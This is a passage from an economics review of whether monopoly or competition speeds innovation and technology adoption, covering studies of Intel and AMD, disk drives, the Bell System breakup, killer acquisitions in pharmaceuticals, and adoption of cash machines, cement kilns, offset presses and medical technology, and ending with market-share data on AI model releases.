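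Evidence from cartels is weaker evidence about a single firm, because cartel members, like the colluding firms in the 2005 model, can still gain at each other's expense by inventing something. A merged firm would have the cartel's money but would lack this motive to spend it on research. A cartel can even strengthen the motive, because firms that can't win customers by cutting prices may try to win them with better products.

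## Industries with one or two dominant firms: processors, disk drives, telephones and medicines

Markets rarely go from two firms to one and back again, so economists have had few chances to observe the same market in both states. Some instead use prices, sales and launch dates to estimate a model of how an industry's buyers and firms behave, then remove a firm from the model and calculate what the rest would do. Others have studied court orders and takeovers that changed a dominant firm's position, and compared what followed with similar cases where no such change occurred.

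### Intel with and without AMD

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Goettler and Gordon estimated how fast processors for personal computers would have improved if AMD, Intel's only serious competitor, had never existed. The two companies sold about 95 percent of these processors, and the data cover the 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004. Goettler and Gordon measured quality by scores on speed tests, which avoids the problems of counting patents.

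In Goettler and Gordon's model, quality rises in steps of about 20 percent. Each quarter, both firms set a price and a research budget, and a larger budget raises the chance of a step. The firm that is behind improves more easily because it can learn from the leader. Buyers compare the processor they own with those on sale and those they expect later, then decide whether to upgrade or wait. Goettler and Gordon chose the buyers' preferences and each firm's research productivity so that the model matched the prices, market shares and rates of improvement in the data. They then solved it without AMD, and again for a planner who counts the benefits to buyers and firms equally.

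| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best processor improves by a step in a quarter | 59.9% | 62.4% | 86.9% |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million | $6,672 million |
| Average price | $194 | $297 | $44 |
| Total benefit to buyers | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion | $4,032 billion |

Processor quality improves about 4.2 percent faster without AMD, so an average step takes 4.8 months instead of 5.0, a difference of only six days. To achieve this, Intel alone spends twice as much on research as the two firms did together. Comparing only research spending would therefore greatly exaggerate the monopolist's lead. Buyers lose $121 billion in total, or about $12 billion a year, because the price rises by half. Profits rise by slightly more than buyers lose, so the combined benefit to buyers and producers is about 1 percent higher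 under monopoly.

If Intel were the only seller of processors, it would still need to innovate to keep its profit, because processors don't wear out and someone who owns the latest one has no reason to buy it again. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements. As the theory of durable goods implies, a sole seller competes with its own past sales. A new chip therefore displaces little of its existing profit, whereas the monopolist in Arrow's model would keep its old profit if it did not innovate.

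Competition with AMD, on the other hand, reduces what Intel can charge for an improvement. Suppose a customer who owns Intel's current chip would pay 100 for a faster one that costs 20 to make. If Intel has no rival, it charges 100 and earns 80. If AMD has a chip that is worth 70 to her and also costs 20 to make, AMD will cut its price as far as 20 to win the sale, which would leave her 50 better off. Intel has to match that benefit, so it can charge only 50 and earns 30. Without a faster chip, Intel would have sold her nothing in either case, so the improvement is worth 80 to Intel when it has no rival and 30 when it does.

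Customers benefit from the faster progress later than the table suggests, because the higher price leads them to keep their processors for longer when Intel is alone. When they upgrade, the new processor is about 5.1 times as good as the old one, compared with 3.6 times when AMD is present. Under monopoly, most people therefore use processors that are further behind the best available, even though the best ones improve slightly faster.

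The result depends on how many customers already own a processor. A firm can sell its current model to first-time buyers without improving it. As more first-time buyers arrive each quarter, the monopolist innovates less and two competing firms innovate more, and with enough of these buyers the two firms innovate faster than the monopolist.

In the model, innovation slows under both monopoly and competition if processors wear out, but it slows more under competition. This holds even if processors lose as much as 20 percent of their quality every quarter. Wear lets a monopolist make repeat sales without improving its processors, but it also shrinks a competing firm's reward for being ahead of its rival, because a buyer who will soon need another chip gains less from choosing the better of two. Monopoly harms buyers more when processors wear out, because the old ones do less to hold down prices.

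Other changes to the model matter more. If each firm ignores the effect of today's price on tomorrow's demand, two firms innovate slightly faster than one. This may help explain why innovation fell so sharply when Pakes and McGuire simulated a merger to monopoly, since their model had no durable goods. How easily the laggard can catch up also matters. When Goettler and Gordon made two firms equally capable and cut what the laggard learned from the leader to about 40 percent of their estimate, the firms innovated 11 percent faster than the monopolist. When the laggard learned nothing from the leader, the two firms competed fiercely until one fell so far behind that it gave up, and then the other slowed down.

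The study is better evidence that losing AMD would have had little effect on the pace of improvement than that it would have sped improvement up, though its authors and some readers see it as support for Schumpeter. The data contain no quarter without AMD, so all the study's results about monopoly come from extending the model to prices well above those in the data. The 4.2 percent is also small compared with the effect of changing the assumptions. The study's finding about prices is much larger and less surprising.

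Goettler and Gordon also studied partial exclusion. AMD had accused Intel of rewarding computer makers that used only Intel's processors, and Intel paid it $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle. In their model, innovation is fastest when such practices keep AMD out of half the market, with a rate 4.8 percent higher than with no exclusion. Buyers benefit most when AMD is shut out of 40 percent of the market. The result differs from Segal and Whinston's because this model has no new entrants that exclusive contracts could discourage.

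### Disk drives: why incumbents were late

Computer makers switched from the 5.25-inch hard disks of the 1980s to 3.5-inch disks in the 1990s, and many companies that made the old size never made the new one. Across several such changes of size, only about half of the established manufacturers ever made the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) studies the disk drive industry from 1981 to 1998 and finds that cannibalisation (Arrow's replacement effect) explains at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. The study is about release more than invention, because firms already knew what the next drive size would be and only had to develop a product and start making it.

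A working version, Igami (2013), describes the method in detail. Igami first uses prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and so how much old business a firm would lose by selling the new drives. He then infers production costs and calculates what each firm would earn with any number of competitors, and so how much a rival's entry would harm it. Finally, he estimates the costs of adoption and entry that best explain when firms adopted the new size, entered the market or left it.

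By this estimate, starting to make the new drives cost an incumbent about $2.0 billion and an entrant $4.6 billion. So greater difficulty doesn't explain why incumbents were late, contrary to popular accounts of sluggish large companies. But the comparison is less clear because an entrant could recover $4.0 billion by selling up when it left the industry, and Igami accepts that entrants may have been better at the innovation itself.

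He then removed each influence from the model separately. The gap in the table is the difference between the percentage of entrants and the percentage of incumbents that had adopted the new size, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Change to the model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation: a separate division makes the new drives and ignores lost sales of old ones | 5.3 |
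| No preemption: firms treat the number of competitors as beyond their influence | 16.5 |
| No cost advantage: incumbents and entrants pay the same | 51.7 |

Removing cannibalisation narrows the gap by 49 percent. The working version gives cannibalisation's share as 51 percent, but on its figures that is the part of the gap that remains. Removing the preemption motive widens the gap by 59 percent, so fear of competitors did speed up incumbents' adoption, but not enough to offset cannibalisation. The timing of their decisions also fits preemption. In the model, an incumbent's chance of adopting in a given year rises to 37 percent in 1988, shortly before demand takes off, then drops to 1 percent because about a dozen firms already make the new drives.

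The cost estimates are less reliable because they depend on how much weight firms give to future profits, which the data can't determine well. Igami assumes that a dollar next year is worth 88 cents today. At 82 cents, the estimated cost is higher for incumbents than for entrants, and the model fits the firms' individual decisions better. He prefers 88 cents because at lower values too few firms in the model adopt the new drives. He gives no margins of error for these costs because the usual way of calculating margins doesn't work for this model.

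These incumbents had many competitors, so their delay is better evidence of the replacement effect than of the effect of monopoly. An appendix to the working version addresses monopoly more directly by considering a sole manufacturer, which introduces the new drives in 1986, three years after the Scottish company Rodime began producing them in volume. But a planner concerned with the welfare of buyers and firms would also wait until 1986, because few people had computers before then and the cost of adoption was falling by about 6 percent a year.

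Buyers still gain only $60 billion over the period under the monopolist, compared with $128 billion in the model of the actual industry and $411 billion under the planner. Since the monopolist and the planner choose the same date, the difference in buyers' gains between them comes from prices. The monopolist spends only $0.8 billion on adoption, compared with $39.5 billion for the competing firms together, because one company sets up production instead of more than a dozen.

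Igami also simulated what firms would do if they risked permanent exclusion from making 3.5-inch drives. Rodime had obtained a patent on the idea of such a drive, though an American court later largely rejected it. In the simulation, the authorities announce in advance that only the first firms to adopt the new size may ever make it. Seven of the eleven incumbents then adopt in 1981, the first year possible. Total welfare is almost unchanged, because lower spending on adoption makes up for a 14 percent loss to buyers. The threat of exclusion can evidently make established firms adopt very quickly, although here they enter a market that barely exists.

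### Disk drives: from a dozen firms to three

*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) follows the disk drive industry from 1996 to 2016, as it consolidated from a dozen global manufacturers to three. Firms in the model decide whether to merge, innovate, enter or leave, so the number of competitors results from their choices. The model therefore allows for innovation's effect on the number of firms, an effect that complicates many cross-industry studies.

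They find that innovation rises with the first few competitors and then plateaus, though the shape varies with the period and with how productive the firms are. On such a curve, a merger that leaves eight firms instead of nine barely changes innovation, while a merger that leaves a single firm can change it substantially. Unlike the British inverted U, a plateau gives no reason to expect less innovation when many firms compete.

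The real industry never fell below three firms, so the curve below that point is again simulated. Igami and Uetake's (2016) working paper recommended blocking mergers once five or fewer firms remained, whereas the published article supports the existing rule of thumb, which sets the threshold at three. The advice also depends on prices and entry costs, so the change doesn't undermine the plateau, but it does suggest caution about the exact number of firms at which innovation begins to suffer.

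### The Bell System opened twice

Before 1984, the Bell System provided more than 85 percent of American local telephone service, carried a similar share of long-distance calls, and made 82 percent of telephone equipment. Its laboratories were among the most productive in history, and their inventions included the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. Competitors complained for decades that Bell kept them out by refusing to connect their equipment and long-distance services to its local networks. Two antitrust settlements addressed the problem in different ways, so researchers can separate the effects of access to Bell's inventions from those of access to its customers.

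The 1956 antitrust settlement required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the innovation that built on Bell's patents by counting later patents that cited them. These citations increased outside telecommunications but not within it, where Bell could still prevent other firms from reaching customers. Free access to a monopolist's inventions therefore seems to do little for innovation in a market the monopolist still controls. Citations are an imperfect measure, since firms may have become more willing to cite Bell's patents once they no longer had to pay to use them.

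The second settlement, announced in 1982 and carried out in January 1984, separated the local networks from the rest of Bell and gave them to seven regional companies. These companies had to give every long-distance company equal access and could not manufacture equipment. Each still controlled the local network in its own region, so the seven did not become rivals. The breakup mainly let other firms compete to sell to the local networks and their subscribers. The local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Bell's manufacturing arm in 1982, but only 58 percent by 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 in five years.

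*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had been active with thousands of closely related fields in which it had not. Patenting by American inventors had grown at the same pace in both groups since 1970. After the breakup, it rose by 19 percent in Bell's fields relative to the others, with a margin of error of 7 to 31 percent. The increase equals 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all American patents. Research spending in the industry also jumped, which makes it less likely that companies were merely patenting more of what they already did.

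Firms with earlier patents account for 63 percent of the increase, and firms already working in the same area of technology account for about half. Capable competitors evidently existed before the breakup but had too few customers to justify more research. The number of technical subfields with at least one patent in a year also rose by about 9 percent, which supports Shapiro's point that several firms will try more approaches than a single firm.

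Bell's successor companies patented about 24 percent less than Watzinger and Schnitzer would have expected without the breakup, a loss of 107 patents a year, which is far smaller than the gain elsewhere. But the successors had 37 percent more highly cited patents than expected. Watzinger and Schnitzer take this as a sign that the replacement effect had held Bell back, and mention the answering machine that Bell developed in 1934 and kept secret.

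The figures for Bell itself are the weakest part of the study. Since no other company was like Bell, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared it with a combination of large firms whose patenting had together matched Bell's in the past. IBM makes up half of this comparison for the total number of patents. The government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced Bell's breakup. If IBM patented more as a result, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

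The 19 percent estimate is more reliable, but innovation in telecommunications might have sped up anyway in the 1980s as computers spread. Comparing each field with closely related ones removes only part of that effect. The patent court created in 1982 is less of a concern here than in the British data because it affected both groups of fields. Watzinger and Schnitzer also find that oil-related patents rose by 15 percent after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. This second case makes coincidence less likely, although demand for petrol was also growing quickly then.

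Bell also differed from the monopolist in Arrow's model because regulators limited what it could charge for local calls. These limits may have encouraged Bell to seek profits in equipment and long-distance calls by excluding competitors there. An unregulated monopolist would have had less reason to do so because it could have raised the price of local calls instead.

### Drug projects that stop after a takeover

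A dominant firm can also prevent future competition by buying the potential competitor. The American company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms, which it sold as Acthar. In 2013, it bought the American rights to develop a synthetic alternative called Synacthen and then did not develop it.

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) is named for takeovers meant to end the target's project. The incumbent buys the project to preempt a rival, then abandons it because of the replacement effect. Suppose a newcomer to the market in Arrow's example is developing a method that would cut the unit cost from 60 to 59, and finishing it would cost another 50. The newcomer would earn 196 by competing with the incumbent, so the project is worth 146 to it. Entry would reduce the incumbent's profit from 400 to 169, so the incumbent would pay up to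 231 to prevent it. Once the incumbent owned the project, it would drop it, because finishing it would add only 20 to its profit, less than the remaining cost.

The study follows more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across two and a half decades to see how often this happens. An acquirer counts as overlapping if it already had a drug or project that targeted the same type of condition and worked in the same way. Projects bought by overlapping acquirers were 23.4 percent less likely to continue than projects bought by other companies. Before the takeovers, the two groups had progressed at similar rates. Established companies bought the projects in both groups, so the general slowness of large organisations can't easily explain the difference.

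As the theory predicts, the effect is concentrated among acquirers with the most profit to lose: those in markets with few competing drugs and those whose own patents still had a long time to run. Cunningham and colleagues also found no sign that overlapping acquirers deliberately slowed projects. They either continued a project or stopped it for good, usually straight away.

Innocent reasons for stopping the projects do not fit the evidence well. The result also holds for targets with a single drug, so acquirers are not simply buying several projects and keeping the best. Only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for the acquirer, and they did not become more productive there, which suggests that the acquirer was not mainly after the target's scientists. Nor were the projects already failing before the purchase. Some acquirers may also have been avoiding scrutiny, because takeovers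 of overlapping projects cluster just below the value at which companies must notify the American authorities, and other takeovers do not.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that killer acquisitions make up only 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their data, and that preventing their effect on projects would raise the industry's rate of drug development by a little over 4 percent. That calculation assumes that the supply of new projects would stay the same. If entrepreneurs start companies partly in the hope of selling them to an incumbent, a ban could also reduce the number of new projects, so the overall effect on society is uncertain.

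Cunningham and colleagues also cite research on mergers in general. Ornaghi (2009) and Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) found less innovation after drug companies merged, while Guadalupe, Kuzmina and Thomas (2012) found that companies innovated more after a multinational bought them. A foreign buyer may bring money and new markets without having a competing product to protect, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. Most such mergers still leave several competitors, which makes them weaker evidence about monopolists than acquisitions in markets where the buyer already had few rivals.

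### Secure and threatened firms compared

Three of the dominant firms in these studies faced little or no competition, two of them only in simulations. In the simulations, Intel improves its processors slightly faster without AMD, while a sole disk-drive maker releases its new product three years later than the first real company did. Innovation in Bell's fields sped up once other firms could reach its customers. How much each firm would earn without innovating helps explain the difference. Intel would sell little to people who already owned its latest processor, so it had to offer them a better one, whereas Bell's subscribers paid their telephone bills every month whether or not it had invented anything.

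Incumbents in both disk drives and medicines faced challengers. The threat made disk drive incumbents adopt new technology sooner than they otherwise would have, but they still trailed entrants that had no old sales to lose. There were too many potential entrants for any incumbent to buy them all. A drug company with one promising challenger can often buy it, and then has the same reasons as a secure monopolist to leave the new drug undeveloped. Competition authorities therefore influence how quickly a threatened monopolist innovates, because they decide whether it may buy its challengers.

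## Whether dominant firms adopt existing technology later

A bank that wants a cash machine can order one, whereas each disk drive maker had to develop its own version of the next drive size. Adoption is therefore the closest historical parallel to releasing a finished AI model. Failed research can't explain late adoption, so the timing of adoption is more direct evidence of a firm's incentives.

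Most studies of adoption record when each firm in an industry first used a particular machine. They then estimate how a firm's chance of adopting in a given year depended on its rivals, its size and its local market. The results conflict, partly because the machines do different things and partly because researchers count different kinds of adoption.

### Cash machines and checkout scanners

Some American towns have only a couple of banks and some cities have dozens, so economists can compare how banks facing very different levels of competition adopt the same technology. *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (Hannan and McDowell, 1984) found that both larger banks and banks in more concentrated local markets were more likely to install cash machines in any given period.

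This may have more to do with how people use cash machines than with market power. A card becomes more useful as its bank installs more machines, and each machine earns more if more people hold the card. A bank with 80 percent of a town's customers can spread a machine's cost over eight times as many people as a bank with 10 percent. Saloner and Shepard (1995), in *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects*, found that banks with more branches adopted sooner, as this explanation predicts.

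According to *Behind the Diffusion Curve*, concentration also seems to have sped up adoption only while a small proportion of the banks in a market had cash machines. Adoption can also affect concentration. Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, found that cash machines won customers from competitors, so a market became more concentrated when its large banks installed them and less concentrated when its small banks did.

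By contrast, Levin, Levin and Meisel (1987) found in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Adoption of a New Technology* that American food stores in less concentrated markets tended to adopt checkout scanners sooner in the early years. Leading firms with large stores also adopted early, as did stores in high-wage areas, where saving a cashier's time is worth more. These differences faded as other firms adopted scanners.

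The same economists later studied how grocery chains spread scanners through their stores after installing the first one. *Market Structure, Uncertainty, and Intrafirm Diffusion* (1992) covered 63 chains in 32 large American cities. Chains with larger market shares adopted scanners sooner but took longer to spread them through their stores, while chains that started late spread them faster. Whether a dominant chain looks quick or slow can therefore depend on whether one measures its first installation or the number of its stores with scanners.

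In *Hypermarket Competition and the Diffusion of Retail Checkout Barcode Scanning*, Beck, Grajek and Wey studied ten European countries from 1981 to 1996 and found that competition from hypermarkets reduced the long-run level of scanner adoption. Some supermarkets closed, and others may have lost too many sales to justify buying scanners. Emek Basker's work on supermarket productivity supports the second explanation, since the early gains from scanners were small compared with the fixed costs.

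### Cement kilns and the cost of sharing a market

Fixed costs matter even more in cement. A precalciner kiln cuts the energy needed to make cement by 25 to 35 percent, but a modern plant costs around $800 million. Trucking cement is expensive, so plants compete mainly with others nearby. *Finding Mr. Schumpeter* (Macher, Miller and Osborne, 2021) studied every American adoption decision from 1973 to 2013 and found that plants were more likely to install the new kilns when they had few competitors nearby, fuel was expensive and local demand was strong.

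In Macher and colleagues' 2017 draft, a plant with 10 percent more nearby competitors was about 15 to 22 percent less likely to adopt the new kiln. A monopolist was nearly five times as likely as the average plant to install it in response to higher fuel costs.

Their explanation is that competition leaves each plant with fewer sales over which to recover the cost of a kiln. In Arrow's market, for example, demand is again P = 100 - Q, and a new kiln cuts the unit cost from 60 to 50. Each plant chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce. Suppose a kiln costs 150, and plants decide one after another whether to buy one.

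| Plants in the area | Gain to the first plant that adopts | Plants that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 1 |
| 2 | 222 | 2 |
| 3 | 206 | 2 |
| 5 | 181 | 2 |
| 10 | 149 | 0 |

Arrow's inventor would collect 400 from the same saving by charging the competitive industry a royalty of 10 on each of its 40 units. A cement plant, by contrast, has to pay for its own kiln and saves money only on its own output. Arrow's ranking can therefore reverse when each firm has to buy the technology separately, even if each firm can keep the benefits.

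The table also shows why a few competitors can be better than none. When there are two plants, both adopt, and in the draft's model the threat of being second can make early adoptions happen sooner. But the economists found no strong sign of such preemption in the data, perhaps because the average plant has many competitors. For the same reason, they apply their results to markets that are at least reasonably competitive, so the figure for monopolists is less certain.

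Strong local demand could also distort the results. It attracts more plants and makes new kilns more profitable, which would hide some of the harm competition does to adoption. The draft therefore uses the number of competitors 20 years earlier, assuming that whatever made an area unusually attractive then has mostly faded.

Plants with many competitors had a low rate of adoption, but they were also more likely to shut their old kilns. Between 1973 and 2013, the number of American cement plants fell from 159 to 95, while total capacity rose by 28 percent. By 2013, precalciner kilns made up 74 percent of capacity.

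### Newspapers with and without a rival

Most American daily newspapers in 1960 had no local competitor, but 62 markets had two independent papers, so researchers can compare monopolists with firms that had one rival. *The Adoption of Offset Presses in the Daily Newspaper Industry* (Genesove 1999) follows the switch from letterpress to offset printing between 1964 and 1977. Offset printed better pictures, which advertisers liked, but it used more ink and wasted more paper. In 1972 a press for a paper selling 50,000 to 100,000 copies cost about $1.2 million, roughly a tenth of the paper's yearly revenue.

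A newspaper with a rival adopted almost three years later than a monopoly newspaper with the same circulation. Once Genesove controls for the size of the local market, the gap shrinks to less than two years and is no longer statistically significant. The gap comes almost entirely from the smaller of the two rivals, which adopted about five years later than a monopoly newspaper of its size. The larger rival adopted at about the same time as a monopoly newspaper of its size.

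The smaller of two competing newspapers should have adopted offset presses first, because early models were too slow for long print runs. Among monopoly papers, one that sold 10,000 copies adopted about six years before one that sold 100,000. Genesove thinks preemption may explain why the larger of two competitors tended to adopt first instead. The larger paper has more to lose, and readers it wins by moving first may not return when the smaller paper improves its printing, which leaves the smaller paper with less to gain from adopting. A paper was much less likely to adopt once its rival had. By contrast, Hannan and McDowell (1987) found that a bank was more likely to install cash machines if its rivals had them.

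Fear of closure could also explain why smaller papers waited, since a press lasts at least 15 years and the number of markets with two competing papers halved during the period. Genesove tests this by looking at markets where one paper closed. The survivor should have invested sooner, but it was less likely to adopt than a paper whose rival was still in business. That fits preemption, since the survivor had no rival left to preempt, but the estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Smaller papers may also have waited because they lacked the money.

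On this evidence, a newspaper with no rival adopted the technology no later than the leading paper in a competitive market. Preemption theory predicts that the leading paper would adopt earlier, and a lead of up to nine months is still consistent with the data.

### Hospitals and fertility clinics

A new medical treatment can draw patients from other hospitals, so business stealing should matter more for hospitals than for cement producers. Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, estimated a timing game in which American hospitals decide when to buy MRI scanners. He found that competition changed adoption dates substantially, mostly through business stealing, with a small but statistically significant part due to preemption.

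This suggests that the most dramatic preemption races in theory don't describe hospitals well. Hospitals hurried mainly because a scanner would attract patients, regardless of what they expected other hospitals to do next. But the split between the two effects comes from simulations, so it depends on whether the model describes hospitals' decisions correctly. Insurance also affected when hospitals adopted scanners. *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care* reports that scanners spread more slowly between 1983 and 1993 where health maintenance organisations, insurers that try to limit the cost of care, had a larger market share. If such insurers prefer areas with many hospitals, a comparison between areas that ignores insurance would understate the effect of competition.

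Fertility clinics allow a more direct comparison between monopoly and competition. Hamilton and McManus (2005), in *Technology Diffusion and Market Structure*, studied the spread of ICSI, a treatment in which a specialist injects a single sperm into an egg. ICSI was more likely to be available in markets with competing clinics than in markets with a single clinic.

Some of that difference could arise simply because competitive markets have more clinics. If each clinic has a 30 percent chance of adopting within a year, a market with three clinics has a 66 percent chance that at least one will adopt. But incentives seem to have differed as well. Clinics that adopted early grew significantly in competitive markets but not in monopoly markets, presumably because a sole clinic already had most of the local patients. Hamilton and McManus also allow that other features of competitive markets may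 have made the treatment more profitable.

Monopoly clinics that adopted the treatment soon after its invention were more likely to delay a rival's entry than those that adopted it later. Some of these clinics therefore faced a threat of entry and had a reason to adopt early, even if the treatment brought in few extra patients.

### Firms that lose their protection

If the threat of entry matters, a sole seller should adopt sooner where a newcomer is likely. Robert Seamans (2012) tested this in *Fighting City Hall* with data on more than 3,000 American cable television systems. Cable companies upgraded their networks sooner where the local government might build a competing one, but were then slower to offer the new services the upgrades made possible. This looks like preemption, since an upgraded network may deter a newcomer even before customers benefit from it. The cause is less certain,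 however, because local governments may be more likely to consider building a network where demand is strong or the existing service is poor.

*What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) studies iron ore mines around the Great Lakes that suddenly faced foreign competition. They had supplied the region's steelmakers for nearly a century without it, because shipping ore there from elsewhere cost too much. In the early 1980s, after steel production fell sharply in Europe and on the American coasts, Brazilian producers offered ore in Chicago for much less than the local price. Output per hour at the American and Canadian mines had changed little in the previous decade, but it doubled within a few years.

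The mines did this with almost no new technology, by changing working methods that had been wasteful for years. Machine operators had not been allowed to make simple repairs, and the repair staff had close to 30 job classifications, each with its own tasks, so machines stood idle while the right person travelled to the site. The mines' own studies found that they needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators allowed to help with repairs.

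The mines competed with each other before the Brazilians arrived, so this was a protected industry rather than a single monopolist. Demand had also collapsed and owners had mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines, which may have persuaded workers to accept changes they would otherwise have refused. But Schmitz cites his earlier work with José Galdón-Sánchez, which found that productivity changed little in Brazil and Australia, where mines faced little or no new pressure.

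It is harder to explain why the mines had put up with the waste. Greenwood and Weiss (2013) note in *Mining Surplus* that companies and unions had been dividing the industry's surplus profits. Schmitz doubts that workers simply took part of their share as easier jobs, because idle machines wasted money the two sides could have shared. He suggests that they may have disagreed about how to divide the savings, or distrusted each other's promises. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz offer their theory of changeover costs partly to explain why competition so often leads to more adoption, but the mines' experience suggests that protection can also preserve wasteful practices that would cost little to change.

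### The answering machine that AT&T put away

In the 1930s, AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, had a working answering machine and chose not to sell it. The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had already built a magnetic recorder, the telegraphone, by 1899. It could take messages, but it failed commercially. Engineers at Bell Laboratories returned to magnetic recording because users could erase a recording and immediately record over it. According to Recording History, they built several steel-tape recorders and eventually a self-contained answering machine.

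In early 1935, the engineer Clarence Hickman had a machine about six feet tall in his office at Bell Labs, according to Communications of the ACM's *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation*. Soon after he demonstrated his invention, AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research on magnetic storage, according to Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*. The story came out only in the 1990s, when the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives.

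AT&T executives said they were concerned that telephone conversations would no longer feel private if the public could easily record them. Smithsonian Magazine, drawing on Clark's research, quotes the company's fear that people would use the telephone much less if they thought a recorder might be connected at either end. AT&T was protecting its income from calls. This was not the usual kind of replacement effect, because the company had no older answering machine to protect.

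A company with competitors might have decided differently even if it shared this fear. Suppose selling answering machines would earn a company 10 a year, but the suspicion of being recorded would reduce total income from calls across the country by 15. A telephone company with no competitors would lose 5 by selling them. One of four equal companies would bear less than 4 of the lost 15, so it would gain about 6, and its competitors would bear the rest of the loss.

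If people valued the privacy they would have lost, AT&T's caution may have done them some good. But AT&T probably overestimated the danger, since Americans kept using the telephone after answering machines became common in their homes in the 1980s. When one company controls the whole network, no competitor can test whether its judgement is wrong.

Hickman's work stayed hidden for roughly 60 years, but Americans did not have to wait that long for answering machines. Machines based on the phonograph existed in the United States from the early 1920s, though AT&T's opposition confined them to the private telephone systems of large firms. Other companies began selling magnetic ones in 1953. A six-foot machine was also far from something most households would have bought in 1935. AT&T's refusal to let customers connect other companies' equipment probably delayed answering machines more than its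 secrecy did, because without that refusal an outside inventor could have sold them despite the secrecy.

The case shows that a secure monopolist may shelve a working product if it expects the product to damage its main business, but it can't show how often this happens. A hidden notebook makes a better story than plastic wire insulation, which Bell Laboratories also invented and which saved the company a lot of money. Competing firms may also abandon good ideas, but historians have less reason to look for those ideas.

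### Size, scale and competition

Firm size explains some of these results. Macher and colleagues list studies that found earlier adoption by larger firms in banking, electricity generation, engineering and hospitals, with steelmaking as the most notable exception. Newspapers are another exception, because the first offset presses couldn't handle long print runs. Adoption seems to depend on how much use a firm would get from the machine compared with its fixed cost, and a large firm can get more use from it even while competing with other large firms.

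Reducing the number of firms can create scale, as in the cement example, which is an argument for some mergers. But competitors can sometimes achieve the same scale by sharing. For example, banks that accept each other's cards can spread the cost of a cash machine over all their customers without merging.

The results also depend on whether researchers measure when each firm adopts or when the first firm in a market does. If a monopolist has a 4 percent chance of adopting a technology each year and four competitors each have a 2 percent chance, each competitor tends to adopt later than the monopolist would, but the chance that at least one of them adopts in a given year is almost 8 percent. The timing of the first adoption matters most when all customers can switch to the firm that adopts first. In cement, however, the estimated slowdown from competition is so large that adding plants to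 an area would probably reduce the total number of new kilns.

Business stealing and scale explain much of the remaining pattern. Competition sped up adoption most clearly in medicine, where a new treatment attracts patients, and slowed it in cement, where a new kiln has a high fixed cost and lowers the cost of making the same product. Cash machines fit this explanation less well. They drew customers from competitors, but banks in concentrated markets installed them sooner.

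The studies therefore don't support a general rule that monopolists adopt late. They more consistently support the narrower claim that a threatened monopolist adopts sooner than a secure one. Cable companies upgraded earlier where a local government might compete with them, some fertility clinics without local competitors seem to have kept rivals out by adopting early, and newspapers became less likely to buy new presses after their only rival closed. Each result has weaknesses, but all three agree, and they come from different industries.

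## How competition drives the release of AI models

Business stealing, which hurried hospitals into buying scanners, could matter even more to AI developers, because their customers can often switch suppliers within minutes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how quickly customers leave one model for another. It used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer. Most OpenRouter customers make software that runs on these models, and they can switch models by changing one name in their code.

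The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers over 138 weeks, from February 2024 to October 2026. Zhang and colleagues have weekly sales and prices for each version, and they estimate its capability from independent test results. A version stays the same after its release, so if its sales fall, the likely reason is that customers have found something better.

### How quickly a model loses its customers

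The study counts a version as frontier if it ranks in the top tenth for capability when it comes out. After a four-week launch period, the typical frontier version loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and 96 percent in a year. Share falls fastest in programming, where it halves in nine weeks. In role-play, halving takes about seven months, and in translation frontier versions lose no share in their first year. Developers rarely change the price of a version already on sale, so they compete mainly by releasing new ones.

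Zhang and colleagues then worked out which versions gain the share that old versions lose. Newer versions from other developers gain about four fifths of it. The developer's own newer versions gain between a tenth and a third, depending on how much more readily customers switch between versions from the same developer than between developers.

This estimate shows who gained, but it doesn't prove that each release caused the loss. The usual test would compare the weeks after a rival's release with weeks that had no such release, but there are hardly any of those, because a leading version faces a comparable new rival more than once a fortnight. In the few four-week periods without one, shares fell almost as fast as in the others (21 percent against 23), perhaps because customers were still moving to earlier releases. The estimate also assumes that the appeal of versions more than six months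 old stays constant. If the cutoff is a year instead, the portion of the loss attributed to rivals drops to a little over half.

The shares also come from a marketplace whose revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. This growth nearly offset the version's loss of share, so if it was still on sale at the end of the year, it earned only 8 percent less than it had after its launch period. A sole developer whose old model kept its share would have earned far more without releasing anything. But better models presumably contributed to the growth in demand, which gives even a sole developer a reason to release them.

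### Business stealing and the replacement effect

The replacement effect in AI looks small in these figures, partly because developers have competitors. If a developer's own successors take only a tenth to a third of the share an old version loses, a new version mostly takes sales from other companies. Merging those companies would turn most of this business stealing into replacement.

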